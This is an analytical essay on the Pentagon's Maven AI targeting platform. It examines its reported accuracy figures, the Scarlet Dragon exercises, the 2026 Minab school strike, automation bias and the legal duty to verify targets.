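The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It led to the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the data-analysis company Palantir that combines many data sources on one digital map. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on the project, put the number of data feeds at about 179. By September 2026 the platform had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

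Image recognition helps find and identify targets, near the start of a longer process. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army developed the platform, lists the steps as finding possible targets, identifying and locating them, narrowing them down to lawful ones, ranking them, assigning them to a unit and firing. On the screen, yellow boxes mark points of interest, and blue boxes mark schools, hospitals and friendly forces, according to Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024), a podcast based on Manson's reporting. NGA took over the image-analysis part in January 2023, according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*.

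Manson told Bateman that language models such as Anthropic's Claude speed up decisions but do not find targets in images.

Viewing angle therefore matters most for objects that move or that nobody has recorded before, because software has to find them in new images. US forces have used Maven to look for rocket launchers in Yemen and ships in the Red Sea, according to Bloomberg. Fixed sites usually come from lists that analysts have compiled over years (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). A fixed site can be mislabeled even if recognition software has never analyzed an image of it.

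### How accurate Maven is

The usual accuracy figures come from Bloomberg in February 2024. People in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. Experts told Manson that the software's accuracy could drop to 30% when an image showed snow or cloud, or when the software was looking for a new type of object. Manson said much of the military's imagery came from the Middle East, so this looks like an ordinary gap in the settings and weather covered by the data. The podcast gives no figure for different viewing angles.

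Later accounts have made the result sound broader. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, applies the 60% figure to "objects" in general. Military Times does the same. It also attributes the numbers to Pentagon data and puts the figure for bad conditions below 30%.

The original figures are also hard to interpret. Bloomberg does not say how many images the comparison used, how long the people had, or whether they and Maven saw the same images. It is also unclear what the 60% measures. If Maven found 60% of the tanks, its value depends on how many false alarms it raised, which is unknown. If 60% of the objects it called tanks were tanks, the result could be very good. In the launcher search, the same precision would mean 60 false alarms for 90 finds, instead of 1,000 false alarms.

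Suppose the figures mean that the software finds 60% of tanks and analysts find 84%, and that analysts check only what the software marks. Together they find at most 60% of the tanks, or about 50% if their misses are independent (0.60 × 0.84). Analysts working alone would find 84%, but only in the images they have time to open. The team therefore finds more tanks than analysts alone only if the software lets them cover more than 1.4 to 1.7 times as much imagery. If the software found only 30% in snow and analysts still found 84%, they would have to cover about three times as much.

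Analysts went through 40% more imagery in a year with the help of computer vision, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*. On these assumptions, that increase would barely make up for the objects the software misses. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different settings and analysts may search beyond the marked objects. In a war that produces ten times more images than people can open, even software that misses 40% of tanks would help a lot.

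Newer official figures cover speed and volume. NGA's director, Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, said that one unit had cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). MeriTalk reports that Maven has more than 20,000 active users. An agency official told The Cipher Brief that processing speed was the best measure of how a year was going, and that delays had improved by 80% in a year. NGA describes Maven's accuracy as high but gives no number.

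Maven's accuracy has probably improved since the Bloomberg figures. The wider platform went through more than 50 rounds of improvement in ten months while the United States was using it to help Ukraine. Bateman and Manson describe teams retraining models overnight because the early ones were not adapted to snow or tanks. Without a published test, outsiders can't tell how much Maven has improved or whether any gain holds for slanted views.

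### The Scarlet Dragon exercises

The 18th Airborne Corps developed its use of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In a live-fire trial in 2020, a program scanned satellite images and suggested a disused tank as a target. People confirmed the target, and the system sent a message to a mobile rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024).

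Later exercises moved from simulations to live rounds, while developers worked in 90-day cycles and soldiers told them what failed. Probasco, who draws on interviews and a visit to one exercise, reports that about 20 people with Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and is reputed to be the most efficient in US military history. The comparison is about efficiency, and Probasco does not report how often either cell picked the wrong target.

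Army leaders hope that such units will eventually make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. For a cell of 20 people, this leaves 72 seconds of one person's time per decision. If two people have to agree, each gets 36 seconds. That might be enough to confirm a tank in a clear image, but hardly enough to compare several images of a building and find out who uses it.

The exercises also provide some evidence that people can notice when the software is failing. Soldiers saw accuracy drop when the weather changed, asked the developers for a better version, and sometimes switched algorithms off. Failures are easier to notice in an exercise than in combat, because somebody knows where the practice targets are and can tell which ones the software missed.

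### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The strike killed 123 children, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which summarises a Bloomberg report from September 2026. A UN-backed mission counted 157 deaths in total. Staff used Maven to prepare the more than 1,000 targets that US forces hit in the first 24 hours of the war, so the case seems an obvious test of the worries about image recognition.

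No published account of the strike describes an error caused by viewing angle. Satellite images had shown the site's new use for years. A wall between the school and the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth by 2017.

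An intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. The Decoder also reports, citing The New York Times, that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it was still recent enough to show the wall, the entrances and the play area.

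Early reports mostly blamed people. In March, a source told Reuters (2026) that the officials who prepared the target appeared to have used outdated intelligence. Sources told Albergotti that analysts had overlooked changes in satellite images and public information about the school. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other technical tools were to blame.

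Later reports describe how the old label went uncorrected through the final checks. The software used to develop targets had built-in warnings to recheck old intelligence, but officials ignored them for "expediency", according to CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The military also has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone started it, according to The Decoder.

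Bloomberg's September report on the Minab school strike also cited overreliance on AI. Its sources, officials familiar with an internal Pentagon review, described a series of preventable lapses. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, Maven had helped cut hours of work to minutes, and some US Central Command staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

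The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 23 October 2026, and the role of AI was still unresolved, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). EconoTimes also says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, but other summaries of the Bloomberg report omit that claim. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that no reporting so far shows AI choosing the school as a target by itself.

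The strike is therefore not evidence that unfamiliar angles have already caused a disaster of this kind. The error was about what people used the building for, and even a detector that worked perfectly from every angle would have correctly reported a building.

Software might have caught the change by comparing old and new images. Albergotti says reviewers who notice something odd would normally ask for such a comparison, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Software could also mistake a difference in viewing angle for construction. Between images taken at incidence angles of 10° and 40°, the roof of a 6 m high building appears to move by 4 m, or eight pixels at 0.5 m per pixel. For a site with a decade of images, an analyst can probably choose two with similar angles.

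Minab is more relevant to what happens after software gives an answer. An old label in a database and a confident answer about an unfamiliar view look much the same to a busy user. Neither comes with any indication that it might be wrong, so safety depends on somebody checking both.

### People and software checking each other

Human analysts are an imperfect benchmark. Before Maven, as many as five analysts might watch one drone feed all day and still miss a lot, according to Bateman and Manson. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson recounts that an early version of the software spotted a person hiding in bushes in Somalia whom no analyst had seen. Analysts had stopped using that software for a time because its flickering and its habit of marking everything annoyed them so much.

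The opposite problem is trusting software too much, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in a simulated flight task. People with a reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events it failed to report, and some followed its wrong advice even when valid instruments contradicted it. People without the aid did better at monitoring. The task did not involve image analysis, so the effect could be quite different in size for image analysts.

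Public evidence on how analysts behave with Maven is limited and mixed. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises switched off software they no longer trusted, while some staff preparing the strikes on Iran reportedly expected Maven to find errors for them. The soldiers may have behaved differently because they had time and feedback.

Even careful reviewers can't fully make up for a long list of false alarms. Suppose analysts check every detection from the launcher search, confirm 95% of the real launchers and wrongly confirm 2% of the false alarms. If haste or trust in the software then raises the share of wrong confirmations to 5%, the results are:

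| Angle | False alarms confirmed | Real launchers confirmed | Other objects confirmed | Share of confirmed targets that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2% | about 86 | 20 | 81% |
| Familiar | 5% | about 86 | 50 | 63% |
| Unfamiliar | 2% | about 48 | 100 | 32% |
| Unfamiliar | 5% | about 48 | 250 | 16% |

If analysts are equally careful, the change of angle alone cuts the correct share of the list from four-fifths to one-third. Haste then halves that share. These error rates are invented, but the calculation shows why having a human confirm every target guarantees little unless someone has measured how often the human is wrong.

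The analyst sees the same slanted image as the software, so both can make the same mistake. Whether the analyst's review helps may depend on how long they can look at the image. In tests by Ollikka and colleagues, people lost most of their advantage over software when they saw each image only for an instant. Analysts get much longer, but their images are much harder to interpret.

Manson's reporting from 2023 and 2024 suggests that people were already doing less of the checking. She counted six points in the military's decision process that involved people. She told Hendrix that, with Maven, computers were replacing people at three of those points and people were becoming supervisors at another. Commanders still made the final decision to strike.

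Staff cuts further reduce the time available for checking sites. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one, according to a Politico report cited by Military Times. Nobody from the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm reviewed the Minab site before the attack, according to Zee News. If checking one site takes half an hour, checking 1,000 takes 500 hours. One person couldn't do that in the last days before a war, but could in about three months of normal working days. Fixed sites can stay on target lists for years, so the speed of the campaign explains only part of the failure.

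Software may be safer for checking an existing target list than for finding new targets. Suppose ten of the 1,000 sites on a list have changed use, and a program that compares images and public records catches seven of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. People then have to review about 57 sites, seven of which are real errors. The share of flags that are correct is similar to that in the launcher search, but there are very few to review, and a false flag takes up half an hour of a reviewer's time instead of putting a harmless object on a target list.

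Palantir has added a tool of this kind since the strike, and it has found some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted by Bloomberg. The Decoder mentions a similar idea, an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps. Business listings showed the Minab school, so such a check could have worked there without any satellite image.

People may still treat unflagged sites as verified. In the example, three changed sites would pass and might get less attention than they would have without the tool. A commander could reduce this risk by having people check a random sample of unflagged sites, which would also help estimate how many errors the tool misses.

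### The duty to verify targets

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers this duty part of customary law, which also binds states outside the protocol, such as the United States. US targeting doctrine also requires commanders to distinguish military from civilian objects, as The Decoder notes.

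According to Hindustan Times, the UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe the Minab strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The mission's report is not binding. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which had received the report, and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

US policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force. As Manson points out in Hendrix, that is a looser standard than having a person in the loop for every decision. The duty to verify is separate, so a person who approves a target after a few seconds may satisfy a rule that requires human involvement without having done everything feasible to check the target.

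What counts as feasible depends on the circumstances, which recognition software can change. Faster targeting leaves less time for each check, but automatic comparisons allow more checks in the same time. A commander who has a comparison tool and doesn't use it arguably has a weaker excuse than one who never had it.

Article 52 adds that if planners are in doubt about whether a school or other normally civilian building has a military use, they must presume that it does not. This protects people only if somebody has a doubt. At Minab, the database still described the school as a military site. An overconfident model, like the one in the Air Force's 2021 test, can remove doubt in the same way.

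In a planned campaign, planners can usually get a recent image of a fixed building from an angle similar to those in the training data. There may not be time to get one of a launcher that might fire within minutes, so the commander has to decide how much to trust a single detection. Developers could make that decision easier by showing, next to the confidence score, the image's age and how far its viewing angle is from the nearest one in the training data.
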